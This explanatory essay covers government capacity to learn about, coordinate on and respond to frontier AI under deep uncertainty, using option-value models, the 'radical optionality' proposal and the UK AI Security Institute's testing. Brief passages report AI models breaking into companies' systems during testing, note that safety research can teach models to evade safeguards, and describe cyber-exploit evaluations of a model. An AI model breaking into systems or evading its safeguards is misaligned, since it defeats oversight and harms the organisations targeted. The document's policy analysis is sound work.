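# How governments can monitor, share, analyse and respond to AI developments under uncertainty

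## Why capacity matters when the future of AI is uncertain

Institutional capacity is the staff, money, legal powers, access and routines that let a public body do a task when it needs to. For artificial intelligence (AI), the task might be to test a new model for dangerous abilities before the public can use it, or to warn an allied country about a flaw in a model already on sale. Governments must decide how much capacity to build and how strictly to regulate AI companies without knowing how fast AI will advance or which of its possible dangers are real.

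Most of the argument is about frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A model can drop out of this category without changing, as more capable models are released, and each law that uses the term defines it differently. Transformative AI is a more speculative idea, referring to AI that would change the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Governments can have frontier models tested today, but they can only prepare for transformative AI, and people disagree about how urgently they should do so.

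An insurer that prices car policies deals with risk, because it has records of many thousands of accidents and can estimate the probability of the next one. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty, where nobody can estimate the probabilities reliably. In *Radical Uncertainty and Artificial Intelligence*, Bun (2023) adds a third situation, taken from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King, in which even the possible outcomes are unknowable. Bun places AI there, partly because some experts expect AI with general human abilities soon while others think it is many years off. This description doesn't fit all of AI, since one can count how often a hiring program turns down qualified women, but it fits the questions that worry governments most. Their situation is usually called deep uncertainty, meaning that experts cannot agree on the probabilities or even on the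 list of possible outcomes.

*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) attributes part of the uncertainty about AI to the way developers build models. As a developer adds data and computation, a model's average error on its training task falls fairly smoothly. The abilities that emerge as the error falls are much harder to predict, and some seem to appear suddenly. One of the paper's examples is OpenAI's model o3, which solved over 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Earlier models had solved 2%, and the mathematician Terence Tao had expected the set to resist AI for several years.

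### Too early to know, too late to act

Law changes more slowly than technology, which writers on regulation call the pacing problem. According to Kolt and colleagues, the computation that developers use to train AI models grew four- to fivefold a year on average between 2010 and 2024. At that rate, a law that takes three years to pass would apply to models trained with 64 to 125 times as much computation as the models its drafters had in mind.

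*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law-review article on some forty years of environmental and safety regulation, describes regulators as often stuck in "catch-up mode". They try to regulate products that are already in wide use, when companies and customers have a stake in keeping them unchanged. For example, governments began to clean up cars only after millions of dirty ones were on the road.

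A faster legislature would narrow that gap, but in a technology's early years it still would not know what to enact. *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018) discusses this second difficulty alongside the first. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described it in 1980. Equitable Growth's *In-use and emerging technologies* quotes his best-known line: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen." Once the need is clear, change has become expensive and slow. A technology shows its effects mostly through use. People have to build it into products, sell those products widely and rearrange their work around them before anyone can see what harm follows, and that rearranging makes the technology hard to alter.

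Kolt and colleagues argue that the case for strong intervention can weaken as evidence comes in. Closing borders against an epidemic, for example, does the most good early on, when officials know least about the disease. By the time they know much more, closing them may no longer work.

*Social Control of Technological Risks* suggests that Collingridge's dilemma is less strict in practice than his wording implies. Some new technologies do harm through familiar mechanisms, such as smoke from burning fuel, which regulators can understand without understanding the invention. Others, like nuclear power and civil aviation, have poorly understood worst failures but are easy to supervise, because the danger is confined to a limited number of facilities that competent organisations run and can fit with several layers of protection. The United States has had one large-scale failure at a commercial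 reactor, at Three Mile Island in 1979, and the projected number of deaths from the radiation is zero. The article's hard cases include technologies whose capabilities are diffuse, expansive and weakly defined. AI arguably has features of both the easy and the hard cases. A small number of companies train frontier models in large data centres, which resembles the nuclear case, but millions of people use the models in ways that nobody listed in advance.

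The same article breaks the ability to control a risk into technical competence, administrative capacity, legal authority and the ability to build political support. A statute provides only legal authority. Tran (2026) points out in *Who Can Change Course?* that regulators may have strong legal powers but too few qualified staff to use them.

Collingridge did not think his dilemma was hopeless. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that later writers cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with his arguments, which include a set of remedies. One remedy is to keep options open, for example by running a system of many small units instead of a few very large ones that depend on specialised and expensive infrastructure. Collingridge was writing about choices between technologies. For a government choosing between policies, keeping options open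 (or optionality) means preserving the ability to choose later, with better information, among policies that would still work. A ministry that simply puts off a decision keeps its power to legislate, but may find when it acts that no available law would still work.

### What it is worth to decide later

Two papers on land use examined the value of being able to decide later. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop wilderness whose future value was unknown. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would cut through public forests. The standard method in such cases was to replace the unknown future value with its average and then compare the two options. Henry showed that this leads to too many irreversible decisions, even when the decision-maker is not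 averse to risk. Preserving the forest keeps open the chance to learn what it is worth before choosing, and the standard method leaves out the value of that chance.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives a compact version. There are two periods, and development in the first cannot be undone in the second. Call the second-period benefit B(0) if the land is still wild and B(1) if it is developed. Both depend on facts that come out only when the second period begins. A planner who has waited can look at those facts and take the better of the two. A planner who ignores the chance to learn has to pick the one with the better average. Writing E for an average weighted by probability, the gap between the two planners is the option value:

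Option value = E[max{B(0), B(1)}] − max{E[B(0)], E[B(1)]}

It can never be negative, because choosing after seeing the facts cannot do worse on average than choosing before.

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's 1994 book on investment reached the same idea by studying firms' decisions. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, an earlier paper by Pindyck (1990), gives a simple example. A factory costs $800 to build and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 now, and next year the price will move permanently to $150 or $50, with equal chances. At a 10% discount rate, building today has a net present value of $300, so the textbook rule is to build. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $386, so the firm gives up $86 by building at once. Fisher shows that this quantity and the one from the wilderness problem are formally the same. The OECD's *Quasi-option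 value*, a chapter in a manual on cost-benefit analysis, cites later work that finds them distinct but related, though the difference matters little for AI policy.

Waiting has value only when there is uncertainty, irreversibility and the opportunity to learn, according to the OECD chapter. If the firm could sell the factory back for $800, it should build today and sell if the price fell. Deciding later has this kind of value only when the choice is hard to reverse. If nothing new will be known next year, delay only loses a year's income.

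The third condition, an opportunity to learn, deserves more scrutiny than it usually gets. Hanemann (1985) notes in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher assumed information arrives with time, whatever anyone decides. That assumption is tolerable for a forest, which botanists will go on studying whether or not a minister asks them to, but it is a poor one for frontier AI. Much of the important information about a new model is held by the company that trained it, so a government learns by waiting only if it has access to the model and employs people who can interpret what they find. Without both, the third condition is not met and the argument for delay fails.

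Irreversibility can favour either waiting or acting now. In *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, Pindyck (2001) points out that society cannot recover the costs of a pollution policy, which favours waiting, but also cannot undo the damage from pollution, which favours acting now. In his illustration, the policy costs $2 billion, and a conventional calculation puts its net benefit at $0.5 billion. But in ten years the harm per ton may turn out to be 50% lower or 50% higher than it is today. Waiting saves an expected $1.330 billion in policy costs and adds an expected $1.243 billion in pollution damage, so waiting is slightly better. When he halves the rate at which the pollution clears, the expected damage from waiting rises to $1.492 billion, and society should act at once.

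A strict AI rule also causes losses that cannot be recovered, in compliance work and in products that companies never build. Delay can also be irreversible, because nobody can recall the copies of a model's weights (the numbers that make it run) once a company has published them. Option value is therefore a way to compare the regret of acting too early with the regret of acting too late, and it does not automatically favour delay. There is also little evidence on how large it is. The OECD chapter reports a study of Costa Rican forests in which option value mattered much less than ordinary questions about what forests are worth. It also reports a small survey about a lake in Iowa, in which the value people placed on not committing early came to more than 75% of what they would pay for cleaner water.

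### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a government suspects that a coming generation of AI models will be dangerous. It can pass a strict rule now, never pass one, or wait and pass one only if it sees the danger coming. The numbers below are invented, and their unit could be billions of pounds.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| p | probability that the danger is real | 0.2 |
| R | cost of the strict rule, which removes the danger if adopted now | 30 |
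| L | loss if the danger is real and no rule meets it | 200 |
| k | cost of building capacity | 2 |
| d | detection rate: the chance of noticing a real danger early enough to act | 0.8 |
| D | extra harm from acting late | 20 |

Regulating now costs 30 whether or not the danger is real. Never regulating costs 0.2 × 200 = 40 on average. If these were the only two choices, the government should regulate now.

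Waiting with capacity, roughly the course that the legal researchers Winter and Bullock propose, costs

k + p[d(R + D) + (1 − d)L]

which comes to 2 + 0.2 × (0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 200) = 18. It may help to imagine a hundred governments in this position. Eighty face no danger and have spent 2 each. Sixteen face a real danger, notice it, and pay 52: the capacity, the rule, and the harm done before the rule took hold. Four miss the danger and pay 202. The average is 18, which is 12 less than the cost of a rule now. That 12 is the option value after paying for the capacity. A government that could learn the truth at no cost and act on it without delay would pay for the rule only in the dangerous fifth of cases, an average of 6, and its option value would be 24. So imperfect detection, late action and the price of the capacity use up half of what waiting could in principle be worth.

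A government that waits without preparing spends nothing (k = 0). It still notices some dangers, perhaps from a newspaper or a company's own announcement, so we assume d = 0.3. Its expected cost is 31, which is worse than that of a rule now. Neither waiting government has passed a rule, but the expected cost is 18 for the one that prepares and 31 for the one that doesn't. Governments also have to fund capacity early. A government that starts hiring in the week a danger appears remains unprepared until its new staff are hired and trained, a delay known as lead time.

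With the other values as in the table, a rule now costs less than waiting with capacity if d falls below 0.4, p rises above 0.35, or D rises from 20 to more than 95. If D reached 170, a late rule would cost as much as the danger itself. Acting late would then bring no benefit, which is the extreme case of Collingridge's dilemma.

Under deep uncertainty nobody knows p, so the 18 is not a forecast. The thresholds are more useful, because it's easier to judge whether a danger is more or less likely than 35% than to give it an exact probability. When informed people disagree about whether p is above or below the threshold, the formula cannot determine the best choice. A government might then turn to robust decision making, which looks for policies that do reasonably well across many possible futures.

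The example so far favours the capacity by assuming that it never raises a false alarm. Suppose instead that in 10% of the safe cases the government wrongly concludes that the danger is real and adopts the rule. That adds 0.8 × 0.1 × 30 = 2.4, for a total of 20.4, and a third of all warnings would be false. Waiting is still better than adopting the rule now, but over a narrower range of values, with d above 0.48 and p below about 0.32.

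The table also assumes that none of the rule's cost can be recovered once the government adopts it. If repeal could recover all 30, the best course would be to adopt the rule immediately, build the capacity anyway, and repeal the rule if no warning came. With no false alarms, that would cost 14.8, compared with 18 for waiting. Repeal would have to recover about 87% of the cost for this course to match waiting, which seems unlikely once companies have redesigned products to comply. Pindyck similarly allows for part of a pollution policy's cost to be recoverable.

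### Four things the capacity has to do

The detection rate depends on whether warnings reach people who can act on them, as well as on who spots the danger. Suppose a government laboratory spots a real danger 80% of the time, but its warning reaches someone with the power to act in only half of those cases. The effective detection rate, d, is then 0.4. Although the laboratory is as good as before, waiting no longer has any advantage over making a rule now.

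Learning, the first function in that chain, means getting information about what AI systems can do and how people use them. It raises d, and each increase of 0.1 in d saves 3 in the example, more than the entire cost of the capacity. Coordinating means passing that information to those who need it in other ministries or countries, and it determines how much of the laboratory's detection rate is preserved.

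Reasoning, or drawing conclusions from the information a government receives, reduces both false alarms and missed dangers. Politics interferes here more than anywhere else. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes a finding by Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters that when the safe level of use for a fishery or similar resource is uncertain, political pressure pushes officials towards the optimistic reading, and people overexploit the resource despite laws meant to prevent it. The same pressure can lead a government to miss the danger from an AI model even when it has all the relevant facts.

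Responding means changing policy once the conclusion is clear, and it lowers D. Governments can shorten the time in which harm accumulates by drafting emergency powers in advance or agreeing with companies how they would withdraw a model. Cutting D from 20 to zero would save 3.2 in the example, about as much as raising d from 0.8 to 0.9. If the danger spread faster, D would start higher and speed of response would matter more.

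Tran derives a similar list of conditions from the literature on technological sovereignty and institutional learning. They include protecting people who challenge a decision, which bears on reasoning, and keeping feasible alternatives to a technology after an institution has committed to it, which he calls retained option value. He also compares the United States, China and France on indicators from the OECD, the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. These indicators record resources and preparedness but largely do not measure whether evidence of a mistake leads anyone to correct it, so a government could not use them to find its own d.

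## The proposal to build capacity first and regulate later

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) argue that democratic governments should hold off on strict AI rules for now and spend heavily on the ability to write and enforce good ones later. Both work at the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), which researches AI law and advises policymakers. In the worked example above, the government that waits with capacity follows their approach.

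The phrase "radical optionality" appeared earlier in a Harvard Business Review article, *Radical Optionality* (Reeves, Moldoveanu and Job, 2023), which recommended the idea to firms that cannot predict their markets. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI applied it to AI policy in a talk at Harvard in April 2025. According to the event page (Berkman Klein Center, *Radical Optionality*, 2025), he rejected both doing nothing and regulating immediately, and favoured tools that help governments learn, coordinate, reason and respond. These are the four functions described in the previous section.

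### Four premises and a fifth

Winter and Bullock rest their case on four assumptions:

1. There is a real possibility that someone will develop transformative AI within ten years.
2. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, what good or harm they will bring, or how society should handle them.
3. A technology that powerful, with both civilian and military uses, will inevitably require some government oversight.
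4. Building the capacity for that oversight takes years, so governments cannot wait until the systems exist.

They do not defend the first premise, but the argument works even if the premise has only a small chance of being true. Bullock (2026), restating the case, extended the horizon to about fifteen years and addressed anyone who sees even a small chance of transformative AI. With the invented numbers of the previous section, building capacity is better than waiting unprepared if the danger has more than about a 2.7% chance of being real. This threshold applies to the chance of danger, which is lower than the chance of transformative AI. Watney's *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions* quotes an estimate that AI has more than a 10% chance of outperforming people at virtually all non-physical tasks within ten years. Someone who accepts 10% and thinks one in five such futures would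 be dangerous would put the chance of danger at 2%, slightly below the threshold. In practice the threshold is probably much lower, because real capacity costs far less than a hundredth of what a catastrophe could destroy.

The second premise is easy to accept. Watney recalls that two or three years ago AI safety researchers favoured including their own research in models' training data, so that the models would understand what people wanted from them. The emerging view is that this research should be left out because it can teach a model to evade the safeguards it describes, so a law based on the earlier advice would now require the wrong thing.

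Winter and Bullock's examples of institutions that misjudged exponential growth support their argument less than they seem to. They cite epidemiologists who played down COVID-19 in early 2020, and the International Energy Agency, which predicted for over a decade that solar power would level off or shrink while the industry kept growing by roughly 25% a year. Both groups were specialists, and their mistake was in the conclusions they drew, so it isn't obvious that more data or more experts would have prevented it.

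To support the third premise, they compare AI with nuclear weapons, which almost nobody thinks private citizens should be free to buy. If transformative AI has military uses on that scale, some oversight seems unavoidable. But enforcing existing law against AI companies is also oversight, and most opponents of new rules accept it. The dispute is over how much new authority governments need, and when.

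The fourth is more questionable. Watney notes that the United States created NASA, DARPA and a national education programme within a year of the Soviet Union launching Sputnik. So governments can found agencies quickly after a shock. But that doesn't mean a new agency can do its job, and NASA began with the staff and laboratories of an older aeronautics agency. Winter and Bullock say the slow parts are recruiting scarce experts, setting up secure testing and information sharing, and designing lawful powers. A crisis can get a legislature to do the legal work faster, but it probably speeds up the other parts less.

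Even if all four premises hold, they support only building capacity, which a government could do while also passing a strict rule today. The advice to regulate later needs a fifth premise, that early rules are often wrong and hard to undo. Winter and Bullock argue for this mainly with the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, a US law on home taping that personal computers made mostly obsolete almost immediately. They add that regulatory regimes are harder to change than people expect. A few chosen cases cannot show how often early rules go wrong. The difficulty of undoing them also matters, because the worked example would favour adopting a rule at once if repeal could recover nearly all of its cost.

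### From keeping options open to spending almost without limit

"Radical" refers to the scale of the effort. In a copy of the essay dated 20 April 2026, Winter and Bullock write that governments should spend "an almost unlimited amount" of money, effort and political capital on optionality, and be "not at all concerned" with the financial cost of any realistic measure that seems likely to do net good. Jack Clark, who works at the AI company Anthropic, quotes a milder version in issue 456 of his newsletter, *Import AI*, with "an extraordinary amount" and "not much concerned" in place of those phrases.

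The April copy supports the stronger wording with a calculation. It says that even if the money for some measure has a 95% chance of being wasted, a 5% chance of some positive effect on the most important invention in history would justify the cost a thousand times over. That requires a measure that works to bring benefits worth 20,000 times its cost, since 5% of 20,000 is 1,000. Watney puts the cost of a US testing centre able to do its assigned job at about $84 million a year, so the centre would have to bring benefits of about $1.7 trillion a year. If AI changes the economy as much as industrialisation did, a good testing centre might conceivably be worth that much. A $10 billion programme would have to bring $200 trillion, which is more than the whole world produces in a year. The multiple might therefore hold for cheap measures, but it can't hold at every level of spending. It would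 have been safer to claim only that the spending would break even, which requires a benefit of 20 times the cost.

The size of the effect matters as well as its probability. In the worked example, a perfect capacity that caught every real danger without delay would save 10 more than the capacity described there, so no improvement could be worth more than 10. The last improvements are also likely to be the most expensive. BCG Henderson Institute, writing about the business version of the idea, warns that options are costly to create because they require risky exploration and add complexity and redundancy. Political capital is also limited, and a minister who uses it on a testing centre has less left for everything else.

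Larger stakes increase the amount worth spending on capacity, but they can also make a strict rule the better choice. Suppose an unmet danger causes a loss of 600 instead of 200, with everything else unchanged. Waiting with capacity now costs 34, because the government still misses a fifth of real dangers, while a strict rule costs 30. The two options cost the same at a loss of 500. The enormous stakes that seem to justify nearly unlimited spending can therefore equally justify regulating at once, which Winter and Bullock advise against.

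They can avoid that conclusion only if strict rules would also cause enormous losses, and they suggest this could happen, because powerful AI might prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic and a richer society could spend more on averting disasters. That may be right, but their case against early rules then depends on a guess about the benefits of AI, which are as uncertain as its dangers. They acknowledge this and say they rely on a rough rule of thumb that new technologies have usually done more good than harm in the long run.

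### What governments would build

The recommendations are more modest than the language about spending.

| Recommendation | What governments would do | Main function |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency and reporting | Make companies publish non-sensitive safety information and give sensitive information to an agency; later, add audits | Learning |
| Whistleblower protection | Protect employees who report serious dangers, even where nobody has broken a law | Learning |
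| Information sharing | Open secure channels between agencies, allied governments and companies | Coordinating |
| Flexible rules and definitions | Use if-then rules and let an agency update the definition of a frontier model | Responding |
| Evaluations | Test models and subsidise independent testers | Learning, reasoning |
| Security of model weights | Write voluntary security standards and tie federal contracts to them | Responding |
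| Hiring | Recruit more technical experts than current rules require | All four, especially reasoning |
| No early federal override of state law | Leave state AI laws in force until a federal policy exists | Responding |

Security is part of responding to AI developments because a government cannot usefully ask a company to delay a dangerous model that a foreign power has already stolen.

Most of the effort goes into gathering information and little into interpreting it well, with hiring the main exception. Winter and Bullock call hiring the most important factor and report that both the United States and the EU are struggling with it. Private employers can pay orders of magnitude more than governments, and US hiring procedures are outdated. They propose a reserve corps of private-sector experts whom the US government could call in during an emergency, and changes to the Intergovernmental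 Personnel Act, a law on staff exchanges, so that agencies could borrow people from companies. They also suggest that the EU speed up its hiring and resist pressure to balance posts among its member states' nationals. Watney wants a similar talent reserve with rapid security clearances, partly because the United States has no quick way to vet the foreign-born researchers who staff many AI companies.

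A reserve corps would cut lead time without the expense of full-time salaries. But many members would probably work for the companies they were advising on. If an emergency involved their own employer's model, the government would especially need independent advice, and the corps would be less able to give it.

Parts of the programme predate the essay. In 2021 Jess Whittlestone and Clark proposed, in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, that governments invest in measuring what AI systems can do and how they affect society, because traditional governance could not keep pace. Their proposal was mostly about how governments could learn about AI. Clark writes that he agrees with all of Winter and Bullock's recommendations and has advocated many of them in recent years.

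The closest relative comes from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. CNAS's *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025) starts from nearer dangers, such as autonomous cyber weapons and AI help with biological weapons. It therefore does not ask the reader to accept a premise about transformative AI within ten years. It recommends that the US government build three capacities:

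- situational awareness, meaning the ability to detect and understand new AI capabilities and risks
- policy agility, meaning the ability to change policy quickly when risks materialise
- incident response, meaning the ability to contain the damage when something goes wrong

Situational awareness covers learning and some reasoning, and the other two are forms of responding. CNAS and LawAI both recommend better testing, whistleblower protection and freer information flow. CNAS goes further on crises, recommending contingency plans for AI risk scenarios, regular exercises with companies, and a formal review after each incident. LawAI says much more about law, especially flexible definitions and the powers of the states. The two lists complement each other, and a government that followed only LawAI's would be underprepared for a crisis. Watney's additions also address crises, and include an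 independent body to investigate AI accidents and near misses, modelled on the US agency that investigates air crashes.

### Two rival answers

Winter and Bullock place themselves between people who would leave AI to the market and people who would restrict it early. Their main example of the market position is Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute. In the institute's *Weekend Interview*, he defends "permissionless innovation", the idea that inventors should not need prior approval. He contrasts it with the precautionary principle, which he calls the "mother, may I" approach. According to the institute's *The high price of regulating AI*, he would allow experiments unless a technology poses a concrete, near-term threat, and would use targeted law against specific abuses.

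In *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2025), Thierer asked a House committee to consider a pause in AI regulation. In September 2025, Thierer told another House panel that Congress should promptly set a clear national framework and stop the "Europeanization" of American technology policy. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a law-journal article, argues more broadly for restraint. It holds that law should not chase technology at any speed, partly because of regulatory capture, in which companies gain control of the agencies that supervise them.

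A "learning period" sounds a lot like Winter and Bullock's own advice, but it differs in how governments learn. If they build no capacity, they learn about AI mainly from its use, as harms appear and courts deal with them. That works for frequent, repairable harms, but badly for a rare catastrophe or a dangerous ability that only the developer knows about. Winter and Bullock's strongest reply is that optimists about unregulated AI usually doubt, without saying so, that it will become very powerful. Someone who expected AI to matter as much in war as nuclear fission would be unlikely to leave it to the market.

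Supporters of early restriction think the same market is failing. Kolt (2024) argues that AI companies underinvest in safety because they are racing each other and are unlikely to pay for the damage their systems do to society. He observes that civil engineers don't treat safety as an extra to add to a bridge afterwards. Giving governments more information would not by itself change either incentive.

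David Krueger, who helped to establish the UK government's AI institute, now describes many of the capacity-building approach's methods as "silly". Merion West's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?* reports that he wants enforceable international limits on AI capabilities and considers ending the production of advanced AI chips the most robust way to stop the race. Others favour licensing, under which a company would have to show that a system was safe before developing it.

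Winter and Bullock answer that governments following a strict precautionary rule would consider the dangers of AI but ignore the harm the rule itself may do. The EU's milder version involves weighing both, and they think it could be compatible with their own approach. They also doubt that restrictions in democracies would make catastrophe less likely, since authoritarian states would continue the research. Finally, they say that drastic measures such as a treaty against frontier AI have no realistic chance in the near future, so even people who want them should support building capacity in the meantime. This last argument is about what legislatures would pass in April 2026, not whether restriction would be the right policy.

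Supporters of licensing have a better reason to want capacity. *Scaling Laws, Radical Optionality*, a podcast discussion (Rozenshtein, Winter and Bullock, 2026), raises the risk of regulating without the expertise to enforce the rules. An official who decides whether a frontier model is safe enough to build needs at least as much skill as one who only monitors it. A licensing agency without that skill would have to refuse every application or accept the companies' own safety claims.

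### Objections to the capacity itself

Market advocates worry that officials given new tools will use them where they aren't needed. Winter and Bullock concede the risk but would rely on elected politicians to supervise the agencies. They also argue that reporting duties, evaluations and hiring reforms do not lend themselves to abuse. Clark, who generally supports the proposal, doubts this. He says a sufficiently motivated government can make an authority far more forceful than its drafters imagined.

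The essay contains an example that supports Clark. Winter and Bullock write that the US Department of War, in a contract dispute with Anthropic, appeared to abuse powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies to punish a domestic company for taking lawful positions. Clark works for Anthropic, so he isn't neutral, but the example comes from the people he is criticising.

The worked example can be used to estimate roughly how much overuse would cancel the proposal's benefit, by comparing a government with capacity, which sometimes imposes the strict rule when there is no danger, with an unprepared government that never does. If the danger has a 20% chance of being real, capacity remains better until the government overreacts in more than half of the safe cases. If the chance is 5%, overreacting in about 6% of the safe cases cancels the whole benefit. The objection is therefore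 stronger when the danger is less likely, which may explain why people who doubt the danger find it so convincing.

Flexible rules also weaken democratic control. An agency can update a regulation faster than Congress can amend a statute, and faster still if it is allowed to skip public comment on drafts. Winter and Bullock accept that governments must balance flexibility against democratic control, but they argue that being unprepared would be worse for democracy, because a surprised government might take over AI development in a rushed, secretive national project. Their argument is plausible, but it does not settle how much power a legislature should delegate.

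In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ended the political independence of the Federal Trade Commission, whose members the president can now dismiss at will. A reader who replied to Bullock's July article argues that this makes it very hard to build an expert staff. The ruling also weakens one of Winter and Bullock's safeguards, since they count White House oversight among the checks on overzealous agencies. If the White House is the source of the abuse, Congress and the courts would have to check it.

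Winter and Bullock largely agree with the critics about the danger that governments will use AI to entrench themselves. They suggest that legislatures bar officials from using AI systems that too readily carry out illegal orders. They also deliberately leave out any expansion of emergency powers such as the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry. Without that expansion, the proposal would do much more to help governments notice danger than to help them act on it within days.

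Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, thinks governance should depend on private mechanisms at least as much as on government. He is now head of strategic futures at OpenAI, according to Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026). Gillian Hadfield and Clark have proposed something similar, a market in which private regulators compete to supervise AI companies. Winter and Bullock reply that both schemes still need a competent government office to license the private regulators and remove bad ones. An industry consortium might also write better standards than a government could, but it could not enforce them on a company that left. Private governance would therefore still require much of the public capacity that Winter and Bullock want, and Bullock considers private regulators compatible with his approach.

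### When to stop waiting

An option is worth less to someone who does not know when to use it. Pindyck's factory owner knows to build if the price rises. Winter and Bullock give a less definite rule, that governments should regulate if it becomes clear that they must do so to meet an intolerable risk to public safety or national security. They do not say what evidence would make this clear, or who would decide. Bullock admits that he can't promise everyone will agree on when the time has come, and another reader replied that this decision is the harder problem.

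Some people think governments have already waited long enough. *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, a 2026 post on the website of LawAI, Winter and Bullock's own institute, argues that the sensible course now is to slow down. It cites recent cases in which AI models broke into companies' systems during testing. Someone who prefers to wait could read the same incidents as a reason to build capacity faster and keep holding off on regulation. It is hard to say which reading is mistaken without a test, set in advance, for when to regulate.

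The proposal's lack of a deadline also makes inaction more likely. A legislature can put off regulating by doing nothing, but to build capacity it must find money, pass laws and hire people. Winter and Bullock report that a Senate bill to set up federal AI evaluations has had no serious chance of becoming law. A government that likes their proposal may therefore put off regulating and build nothing, which in the worked example is worse than a strict rule now. AI companies might be comfortable with that outcome. The Future of Life Institute's podcast interview with Bullock, *How to Govern AI When You Can't Predict the Future*, includes a segment on "industry convenience concerns".

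Governments could reduce the problem by publishing the conditions under which they would stop waiting and regulate. With the numbers in the worked example, a government would stop waiting if it came to think the probability of danger was above 35%, or if it found that its chance of noticing a real danger was below 40%. Under the second condition, a failure to build capacity would be a reason to regulate sooner, so companies that wanted to avoid strict rules would have a reason to support a competent testing agency. CNAS recommends a step in this direction. It wants the White House science office and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, to plan for compulsory testing and information sharing in case voluntary arrangements prove inadequate. The plan would work as a trigger only if somebody defined "inadequate" before the arrangements failed.

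## A government laboratory that tests AI models: the UK AI Security Institute

The British government set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the month it hosted an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. It renamed the institute the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. AISI tests frontier models for abilities that could threaten national security or public safety, often before their public release. It calls itself the first state-backed organisation dedicated to making advanced AI safe, so it probably has the longest record of what such a laboratory can do for a government.

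AISI produced results fairly quickly. According to its *Fourth progress report*, by May 2024 it had more than 30 technical researchers, had announced an office in San Francisco and was publishing its first technical results. Winter and Bullock assume that such capacity takes years to build. AISI appears to have built it in half a year, but it took over from an earlier government team, the Frontier AI Taskforce, according to a minister's evidence to the UK Parliament. It also needed two years of testing before it published its first overview of trends.

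AISI is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and has no statute of its own. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported in June 2025 that AISI would receive £240 million from the government's multi-year budget. DSIT's research plans divide this into £60 million a year from 2026–27 to 2029–30, slightly less than the £66 million for 2025–26. In October 2026, after a series of incidents with AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own), the government announced another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. If AISI spends this over the same four years, its budget for the period will be 50% larger than ministers planned in June 2025.

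Money matters to AISI mostly because it has to attract staff. Ministries must follow civil service rules on hiring and pay, and AI companies pay far more. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) nevertheless credits AISI with bringing top technical people into government for less than they could earn elsewhere. It calls these people AISI's most critical asset and warns against spreading them over too many tasks. The leadership has been less settled. Beaumont (2025) had joined as director a few months before writing *Our 2025 year in review*, and by the following September Henry de Zoete held the post.

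### Access without a legal right to it

AISI cannot order a company to hand over a model. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, stresses that AISI is not a regulator and depends on voluntary cooperation. Companies that cooperate get expert testing from people who have examined their competitors' models, and they stay on good terms with a government that may one day regulate them. They are still free to stop cooperating.

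Computer Weekly reported that in 2024 another committee of MPs raised concerns that some developers had not given AISI the early access they had agreed to at Bletchley Park. The clearest refusal came in September 2026, when Anthropic released its Mythos 5.1 model to approved partners without letting AISI test it first. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* describes this as the first time AISI had been left out of pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. De Zoete told MPs that no organisation outside the United States had been given access to Mythos 5.1. He also said that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

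Later that month the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had reviewed them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say access returned after 17 days. Ministers never confirmed that AISI had lost access more widely. In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that, when asked how secure the arrangement was, he said a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

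If a company withdraws its cooperation, AISI can still test any model whose weights are public, and once the company sells access to a model, AISI can presumably buy it like any other customer. But AISI would lose access in the weeks before release, when a warning is most useful, and it would have to test the version with the company's safeguards switched on.

### One evaluation, from access to report

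AISI's work on Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, shows how an evaluation runs. Anthropic gave AISI access to a version of the model, and AISI tested how well it could attack computer systems. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* sets out the results.

Testers began with "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which the model must find and exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve hidden text. AISI sorts these by difficulty, from tasks for people without expertise to tasks for experts. On the harder levels, it gave each model five attempts, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. Tokens are the fragments of words that a model reads and writes, so a token limit works like a limit on thinking time. No model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025, but Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time.

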